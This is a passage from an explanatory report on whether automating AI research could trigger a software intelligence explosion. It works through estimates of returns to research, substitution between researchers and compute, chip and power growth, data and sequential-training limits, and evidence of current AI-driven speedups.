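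If β stays at 1.01 but λ falls to 0.71, r is about 0.70 and the loop fades. Each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last.

| Doubling of software quality | Months taken if r = 1.39 | Months taken if r = 1 | Months taken if r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 6th | 1.1 | 4.5 | 12.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 4.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine | 17 | 40.5 | 107 |

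After 17 months, software is about 500 times better in the accelerating case and eight times better in the fading one. By then, progress in the fading case has slowed to a little over half its original pace.

The 17-month figure depends on the starting pace. If algorithmic efficiency only triples each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the first doubling takes about 7.6 months and all nine take 29 months. But a company that had just gained millions of automated researchers might start much faster than today's pace, which would shorten every doubling time.

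λ is also suspiciously high. At 1.40, it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers who work in parallel usually get in each other's way. While r determines whether progress speeds up, how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, each doubling would take 82 per cent as long as the last, and progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster.

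The equation also can't hold for long. If the intervals keep shrinking by the same proportion, they add up to less than 19 months, and software quality would become infinite at the end of that time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips have limited speed. As software approaches its physical limits, r must eventually fall below 1.

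When r is below 1, the loop fades and can't sustain its own acceleration, but progress can still be rapid when automation first arrives. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and full automation has cut the first doubling to one month. If duplicated effort is ignored, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves roughly thirtyfold in those ten months. The same improvement would take nearly two years at a steady doubling every 4.5 months.

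### Reading r from the past

Researchers can estimate r before anyone automates AI research, as long as ideas get harder to find at the same rate for people and machines. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual reasoning. If algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, the loop should accelerate once better algorithms supply that effort.

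The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of the number of researchers. If efficiency has grown by 60 per cent a year and the number of researchers by 40 per cent, r is about 1.5. This follows from the growth equation because E^λ/A^β has to stay constant when A and E both grow steadily, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E.

The shortcut fails when growth has not been steady. If a field stopped hiring, its software would still improve for a while, and dividing by zero growth in researchers would make r infinite. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a large error of this kind when the shortcut was applied to Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year, while the number of tests its developers ran each day grew by 23 per cent. Dividing these gives an r of 2.4, which implies acceleration.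 Fitting the full equation to 255 measurements instead gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which implies that the loop would probably fade.

AI research has no record as detailed as Stockfish's. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate, with the compute needed for a given result halving about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measured research effort by counting the distinct authors who had published in the field. With so little data, they used a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it to fit the evidence. Their starting range for r was about 0.03 to 37. The central estimates were 1.44 for computer vision (90 per cent range 0.82 to 2.42) and 1.58 for reinforcement learning (0.46 to 3.67).

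Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published new estimates in 2025, which Chan and colleagues use in their example. The central values ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with computer vision near the bottom and language models at the top. The 90 per cent range for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. For computer vision it was 0.73 to 2.09, and for reinforcement learning 0.38 to 2.71. Language models matter most for the loop, but the estimate for them also relies on counts of authors and an average rate of progress.

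Forethought arrived at a wider range, from about 1 to 4, partly by allowing for improvements that these estimates miss. It also considered algorithms in general, whose median efficiency had grown by 28 per cent a year while the number of programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7 per cent. That gives an r of 4, a figure Forethought says to treat with particular caution. It lowered its overall range to 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips, so the loop could either speed up or fade.

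The separate values of λ and β are even less certain than r. For computer vision, the 90 per cent range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. Longer records do not necessarily help. Erdil and colleagues also studied the American economy from 1948 to 2014, when productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step. The 67 yearly figures gave only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent ones would. A λ of zero, meaning that extra researchers make no difference, is hard to believe, but the data could not rule it out. Such records can therefore reveal little about what would have happened with more researchers.

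### Errors in both directions

Counting authors can make the estimate of r too high or too low. Suppose efficiency doubled four times while the number of authors in a field doubled three times, which gives an r of 1.33. But some of the ideas came from neighbouring fields, as when language models adopted network designs from computer vision. If the number of contributors, including those in neighbouring fields, doubled only twice, r should be 2, and if it doubled five times, r should be 0.8. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow counts often grow much faster in a young field because they start with so few people, which would make r look too low.

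Growing compute probably made r look too high. Companies bought more chips while researchers improved the software, and some improvements work much better on large models. The transformer, for example, saves a lot of compute in a large training run but relatively little in a small one. Part of its measured gain therefore came from larger runs, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep making its runs larger.

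Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an analysis that attributes a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular innovations. Innovations whose benefits depend on scale account for 2,700-fold, leaving only about 2.6-fold from those that would help equally at any size. That remainder is equivalent to about 9 per cent a year. Dividing this rate by the recent growth rate of research staff at AI companies would make r about 0.1.

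That is probably too pessimistic, because automated researchers could still find new methods that suit the scale they already have. But researchers have repeatedly had a new scale at which to look for easy improvements, and they wouldn't with a fixed stock of chips. A shortage of compute for experiments could lower r further.

Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training, but some improvements in post-training or scaffolding have helped as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would in particular domains. Forethought thinks that sources of progress like these, which multiply the gains from better training, could raise r by up to a factor of two. It suggests that capability gains that efficiency measures miss could plausibly do the same.

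Nobody has measured these errors well enough to say whether they cancel out. The effect of growing compute casts the most doubt on predictions of a software intelligence explosion, because that explosion would have to happen without new chips.

### More researchers or better ones

Setting E equal to kA treats a smarter model as a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is implausible for people, it may be for copies of a model too.

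Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of inference compute produces on those tasks, and it includes doing them better as well as with less compute. Research needs every kind of task, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another.

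Efficiency alone eventually runs into the tasks that only people can do. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks. If research needed all tasks in fixed proportions, even unlimited AI labour could raise output only tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's formula for this ceiling is

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) measures how easily work on one task makes up for work on another. With σ at zero, the formula gives Amdahl's tenfold limit. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the ceiling is about 370 times the output of the human researchers alone. That leaves a lot of room, but progress would still stall if the share of human-only tasks stopped shrinking.

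The speedup from better capabilities alone also has a limit. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 automated ones. Teaching the models new tasks helps the company use this labour better, but the total never exceeds the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. The company can run more automated researchers on the same chips only if the models become more efficient.

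Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two returns to be above 1. The efficiency return is the r of the standard equation, measured by the cost of running a model instead of training one. The capability return is the number of times the human ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The lower of the two determines the long-run path of progress. In this model, progress can accelerate without limit if the human share shrinks quickly enough, even though AI never takes over every task.

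To estimate the efficiency return, Tadepalli combined four measures of algorithmic progress, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running open models on a set of graduate-level science questions. The combined measure grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86. The efficiency return is their ratio, 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

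There is no list of AI research tasks against which to measure capability, so Tadepalli used METR's time horizon. If AI can do every task up to its time horizon, a longer horizon lets it automate more of the work. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. After removing the part of the horizon's growth that came from more training compute, Tadepalli estimated the capability return at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

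The capability estimate is the less reliable of the two. It depends on how common long tasks are, and only 15 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks longer than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4. Assuming that tasks cannot substitute for each other at all has a similar effect, and making both changes lowers the return to about 0.5.

How long a task takes people may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Choosing which project gets the chips might take half an hour and writing its code a week, but the choice could be much harder to automate. Models' poor record on research judgement suggests that the human share of the work may shrink more slowly than the time horizon implies.

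Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of cases. Only the capability return was above 1 in another 37 per cent, only the efficiency return in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. These percentages describe uncertainty within the model, and Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The model leaves out experiment compute.

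Separating capability from efficiency changes the answer less than the objection about students might suggest. The efficiency return, r, was above 1 in 56 per cent of cases, and adding the capability condition lowered that share by only seven percentage points, so most of the doubt was already in r. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

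The split also leaves out a possibility that would strengthen the loop. Once AI can do a task, Tadepalli's model counts any further improvement on it as greater efficiency, equivalent to more labour. But an AI with much better research judgement than any person might be worth more than any number of weaker ones. Chan and colleagues point out that in that case, capability gains would increase research labour by more than the standard equation assumes.

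### Adding chips and revenue

If the software loop fades on its own, other loops could still accelerate AI progress. AI can help engineers design better chips, help factories make more of them, and earn money that pays for both. Each of these adds automated researchers, because their number depends on chip supply as well as software efficiency.

The effects of software and hardware research add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency 0.7 times and the computing power of the chip stock 0.6 times. Neither alone is enough to sustain an acceleration. But the automated workforce is proportional to efficiency multiplied by computing power, so it doubles 1.3 times, which is more than enough. This sum assumes that AI does all the research in both fields.

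Past returns to research look higher in hardware than in software. Forethought estimates them at about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. A return of 7 means that the cost of computing halved seven times each time cumulative research spending doubled. Forethought suspects that both figures are somewhat too high. The figures are also based on spending, which pays for laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, so they are not directly comparable with estimates based on the number of researchers.

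Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The order is plausible because building another factory of a known design doesn't require a new idea. But factories take time to build, so the chip production loop is among the slowest to start.

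*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that covers all these loops. It models the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software, for example, can speed up chip design, and better chips can speed up software research. There is also an economic loop, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The standard condition that r must be above 1 is the special case in which only software feeds back into research.

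World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that growth can become explosive if AI lets machines replace some human labour and every dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. In an ordinary economy, each additional machine adds less than the last because there are only so many people to work with it.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors. Output became infinite within six years. Infinite output is as unrealistic here as in the 17-month example, but the simulation shows that a small amount of automation elsewhere can strengthen the software loop considerably. Tasks that are hard to automate did not prevent the explosion as long as automation advanced quickly enough. Data from software research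 provide little evidence about whether automation would advance that quickly in chip factories and construction.

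## Limits from compute, data and time

Most estimates of r treat research labour as the only input to software progress. Automated researchers would also need chips for themselves and their experiments, data to learn from and time to get results. If any of these ran short, a company could have far more researchers than it could use, and the feedback loop could weaken even if the estimated r was high enough to sustain it.

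### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough compute to run 100 tests a month. It then gains 900 automated researchers but no new chips. If every idea needs its own test, the company still gets only 100 results a month, and the new researchers mostly wait. In that case, researchers and chips are complements. But the new researchers could make each test more useful by checking the code for mistakes before a run, stopping runs that are clearly failing, and working out beforehand which of ten ideas is most worth testing. If this makes up for the missing chips well enough, researchers and chips are substitutes.

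The elasticity of substitution measures how easily researchers and chips can replace each other. At zero, research needs both in fixed proportions. Below 1 they are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. The table shows how much research effort grows when a company adds researchers but no chips, assuming both inputs have equal weight in the standard formula.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the researchers | A thousand times the researchers |
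|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | about 330 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double research effort.

The elasticity also changes the condition for acceleration. If it is above 1, the usual rule holds and progress accelerates when r is above 1. If it is exactly 1, progress accelerates when r multiplied by labour's weight in research is above 1. With a weight of one half, the r of 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' example becomes 0.70 and the loop fades. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

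In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If a company can easily replace staff with chips, it should respond by buying many more chips per employee, and these companies did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes researchers and chips strong substitutes.

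Their other model measures chips by how many experiments close to the size of a frontier training run they can support. These experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on them, as would be expected if labor could not replace the experiments. The model's estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and makes labor and compute almost perfect complements.

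The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments had to grow along with frontier models. If small experiments were always good enough, companies bought more computing power because it was cheap. But if researchers needed experiments close to full size, companies had to buy it, and automated researchers might need it too.

The data are too poor to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. An error in this ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The evidence for substitution also weakened when they calculated compute prices differently, because the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

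Companies spend heavily on experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. About 10 per cent of that went on the final training runs of released models, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs took about 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

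The OpenAI estimate relies on investor documents that journalists had seen, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. The shares are of spending, and experiments make up a smaller share of computation because chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final training run.

A company could not free much compute by cancelling its final training runs. If they use 10 per cent of the total, cancelling them all would give everything else only 11 per cent more compute. Automated researchers would instead have to learn more from their experiments.

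One way to run more experiments with limited compute is to test ideas on small models and extrapolate. If tests using a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run were reliable, a company could run 1,000 of them with the compute for one frontier run. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind makes research faster but does not change whether it accelerates. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. More efficient software would not necessarily help either. A method that halves the compute needed for training also lets the company train a better frontier model with the compute it saves. If experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, the company can run no more of them than before.

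In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute was needed to develop 36 innovations behind the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available models, by tracing each to the paper that introduced it. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of calculating the same result. The transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips.

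Barnett could count only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and later work that confirmed a method at larger scale. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the compute needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This rough comparison suggests that experiments have grown along with frontier models, but more slowly. Some of the experiments' growth may simply reflect researchers using the larger machines they had.

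### Gains that need bigger training runs

Even if small experiments are enough to find a new method, it may help much less without larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance.

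Most of the components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. They included the move from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer. Adding published estimates for improvements not included in the tests, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

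They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7 at that scale, and the remaining innovations by a factor of only 2.6.

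These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on size account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli's total of 6,930-fold appears to come from an earlier version of this analysis, which had the same 2.6-fold remainder.

Efficiency gains that grow with scale can make software seem to improve when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a company trains the same type of transformer every year, with more compute each time. Because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, the company's efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, but it does not rise relative to an ordinary transformer. The apparent progress would stop if the company stopped increasing its compute.

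A fixed stock of chips could also cause researchers to miss good ideas. A method that would be very valuable in a large run may look mediocre or even harmful in a small test, and researchers who can't expect to do a larger run might discard it.

The size of these effects is uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights and extrapolated to runs that used vastly more compute, which magnifies small errors in the measured trend. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap, since researchers have spent much less effort on scaling it. The analysis stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent progress in reinforcement learning. According to one estimate it cites, the move to models that reason at length before answering was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost more to run.

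There is good reason to doubt that software progress would stall on a fixed stock of chips. Because compute was growing, researchers found methods that benefit from scale. A company that expects its next training run to be four times larger will look for methods that work well at that size, but it would look for other methods if it expected no new chips. Barnett likewise expects that scarce compute would lead researchers to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and concentrate on methods that need less of it.

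No frontier company has had to work this way, so the reply is untested. The history of the transformer supports only part of it. Researchers discovered the design with just eight chips, but most of its eventual value came from the enormous growth in compute that followed. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers might keep making discoveries but gain less from each.

### How many AI researchers one company could run

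AI companies already have enough chips to run an enormous workforce, if models become good enough to do the work. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate around 10 trillion (10^13) tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives

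10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. If the number of tokens in a day's work is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 2 million to 200 million.

In autumn 2025, Epoch AI made a similar estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. It calculated how many tokens OpenAI's chips could produce, then checked the result against the number of messages ChatGPT was sending. Both methods gave roughly 20 trillion tokens a day, so this half of the calculation is fairly reliable.

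The number of tokens that equals a day of human work is much harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a day's work, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

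Agents on long projects may use far more tokens than this, because they reread their notes and code at every step. At 50 million tokens for a day's work, 10 trillion tokens a day would support only 200,000 AI researchers. Most of these chips also serve paying customers, whose money helps buy more chips. Even at the lower token use, a company that gave a tenth of its inference compute to research would have 2 million AI researchers instead of 20 million. But even 200,000 is many times the few thousand people who do this work at a frontier company today.

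The AI workforce could also grow quickly. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the task. At those rates, the same budget would run 100 times as many AI researchers after between eight months and two years. Part of the fall came from better chips, so growth would be slower with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

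A larger workforce leaves fewer chips for each researcher's experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in autumn 2025 and used 44 per cent of it to run models. That left the equivalent of about 620,000 chips for training and experiments. Divided equally, these would give 3,000 human researchers about 200 chips each, while 20 million automated researchers would have one chip for every 32 of them. A company would probably run far fewer automated researchers than it could and use some of the freed chips for experiments.

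### How fast chips and power are growing

New chips would ease all of these shortages. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found that signs of a further slowdown were statistically insignificant and suggests they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

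According to figures Epoch AI published in November 2026, the number of tokens that the world's AI agents can generate rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. If this continues, companies will be able to add automated researchers faster than they can add compute for experiments.

The leading developers are also expanding faster than the industry as a whole. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One of the largest sites, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. It cost around $35 billion and can draw about 1.1 gigawatts of electricity.

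Frontier training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year for long if the supply of chips grows only 2.5-fold. For a time, a developer can buy a larger share of the world's chips or devote more of its own to a single run. Epoch AI points out that after that, the whole industry would have to build faster, when its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Shortages of money or electricity could prevent a sharp jump in capabilities. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. They would then have to borrow or find the money elsewhere. AI already uses tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, comparable to New York state's consumption.

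Slower growth in compute would slow AI progress even if software continued to improve at the same rate. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. If growth in training compute fell to 2.5-fold, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold, and progress would be about a quarter slower on a logarithmic scale. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that software progress would slow too. If algorithmic efficiency then only doubled each year, effective compute would grow fivefold and progress would be about 40 per cent slower. Government limits on compute would have the same effect.

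Once a software intelligence explosion had begun, growth in the chip supply would matter much less. In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, software becomes about 500 times better, while computing capacity would rise less than fourfold if it continued to grow 2.6-fold a year. The loop would have to run largely on the chips that existed at the start. Slower growth in the chip supply before the explosion would matter more, because it would delay full automation or leave companies with fewer chips when automation arrived.

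### Quick checks and slow trials

AI developers have relied heavily on text from the internet and on examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for models that outperform them.

Developers can get more out of the text they have. Gundlach and colleagues mention a carefully filtered dataset whose creators claimed a tenfold gain in training efficiency, although most older web datasets differ in efficiency by about threefold or less. New training methods can also help models learn more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that most algorithmic progress has worked this way, which would make a data shortage less likely to stop the feedback loop.

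Models can also produce their own data where software can quickly check the answers, as in programming and much of AI research. AI companies have detailed records of their own research to train models on, and no other industry has records as useful for this.

But some AI research takes much longer to test. Timing a faster kernel takes seconds, while finding out whether a new network design works at full scale may take weeks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is quick, and they warn that this could produce a temporary "growth spurt" instead of a lasting acceleration. For example, if kernels already use half of a chip's theoretical speed, no agent can make them more than twice as fast. Once agents have used up the easy gains, progress depends on work that takes longer to check.

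In fields such as biology, much of the feedback has to come from the physical world, where experiments are noisier and more expensive than running a program. If an experiment on living cells takes a month, a laboratory can run hundreds at once, but it can use the results to plan the next set only twelve times a year. AI could choose better experiments or replace some of them with simulations, but someone would still have to check the simulations against real cells.

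A shortage of biological data would not necessarily slow the loop, because improving AI software doesn't require knowledge of living cells. AI could therefore become much better at programming, mathematics and AI research while progressing more slowly in medicine. Cunningham and colleagues would call this a "narrow" acceleration.

### Work that has to happen in order

Some delays would remain even with unlimited chips and data. Training a frontier model takes months, and each step of the calculation depends on the one before. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 lasted between 90 and 165 days.

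If every new model needed a three-month training run, a company could train at most four generations in a year, one after another. To fit three years of progress into that year, each generation would have to deliver nine months' worth. That may be possible, so three-month runs do not rule out a sharp jump. But they would make it hard for progress to keep accelerating as the growth equation predicts. In the 17-month example, the sixth doubling of software quality takes about five weeks and the ninth about two, both much shorter than a single training run.

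A company could shorten its training runs as its methods improved. If training became twice as efficient, the company could either match its previous model in six weeks instead of three months or spend the full three months training a better one. Shorter runs would let it learn from finished models more often, but each run would produce a smaller gain.

The more promising way around the delay is to keep improving an existing model through post-training and better scaffolding. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far this can go. Eventually, researchers may find a better network design or pre-training method that the old model cannot use, and the company will have to train a new model from scratch.

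Experiments also have to happen in order when each depends on the result of the last. Suppose a line of research needs ten such experiments, each runs for two days, and people spend two days interpreting each result. The work takes 40 days, or just over 20 if AI interprets each result in minutes. A thousand more AI researchers could pursue other lines of research at the same time, but they couldn't finish this one sooner unless they found a way to shorten the experiments or run fewer of them.

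The usual growth equation puts no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Doubling their number always speeds it up by the same proportion, however many a company already has. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

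Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up a problem and combine their results. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the capacity to coordinate them. If a company had a million automated researchers but could coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 would contribute nothing until its methods improved.

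The effect of automating research also depends on how quickly coordination among researchers improves. If it improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, r, the returns to research effort, determines whether progress accelerates. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

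AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy of a model can start with everything its colleagues know, and copies can share code and experimental records without months of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large gain when AI replaces human researchers, though perhaps only once. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make a team of AI researchers more varied than a human team, but AI researchers are currently much less varied.

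Trammell proposes measuring this limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work. If better coordination tools raised that size quickly, a workforce of millions would be much more useful than the agents' repetitive attempts at the speedrun suggest.

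## Whether AI is already accelerating AI progress

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run models that write code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But the figure measures compute use rather than research output, and agents can spend a night on experiments that all fail or on work that staff would have finished the next day anyway.

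AI agents may do useful research without speeding up progress. New ideas get harder to find, so a company has to keep adding research effort just to improve its models at the same rate. If agents supply effort that would otherwise have come from new staff, they could do half the research without making progress any faster.

If AI is accelerating AI research, models should be improving faster than before, and by more than extra chips and staff can explain. Researchers could also measure how much more a team achieves when it switches to a better model. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomized trial of this kind inside an AI company. Without one, they made a rough estimate from published figures.

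### A test for a partly automated loop

The usual condition for acceleration, that r is above 1, assumes full automation. Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition that also works while people still do much of the research. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

The return to research is r, where research effort now includes compute as well as people. The other two terms are elasticities. If AI did all the research and every gain in efficiency produced an equal gain in research effort, the two elasticities would multiply to 1, leaving the usual condition.

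For the first term, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return 1. For the third term, they compare models' ECI scores with the compute used to train them and get 6.5, meaning that a doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points. They assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency brings the same gain.

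The second term therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by at least about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

At that threshold, doubling efficiency raises capability by 4.5 points. Each point increases research effort by about 15 per cent, so 4.5 points roughly double it. With a return of 1, that is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time as before.

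To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff themselves estimated, the gain per point is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent. The three terms then multiply to 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. A doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about 48 per cent, so the next doubling takes longer.

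A loop of this strength can still speed up progress. When new staff and chips improve the software, better AI adds another 56 per cent to the gain, then 56 per cent of that, and so on, so the total approaches 2.3 times the original gain. If these values stayed constant, software progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, but it would slow if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

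### How the verdict could change

All three inputs are uncertain. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 15% | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 0.21 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 0.47 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 1.18 |
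| Efficiency gains add half as much capability | 31% | 0.28 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 0.28 |

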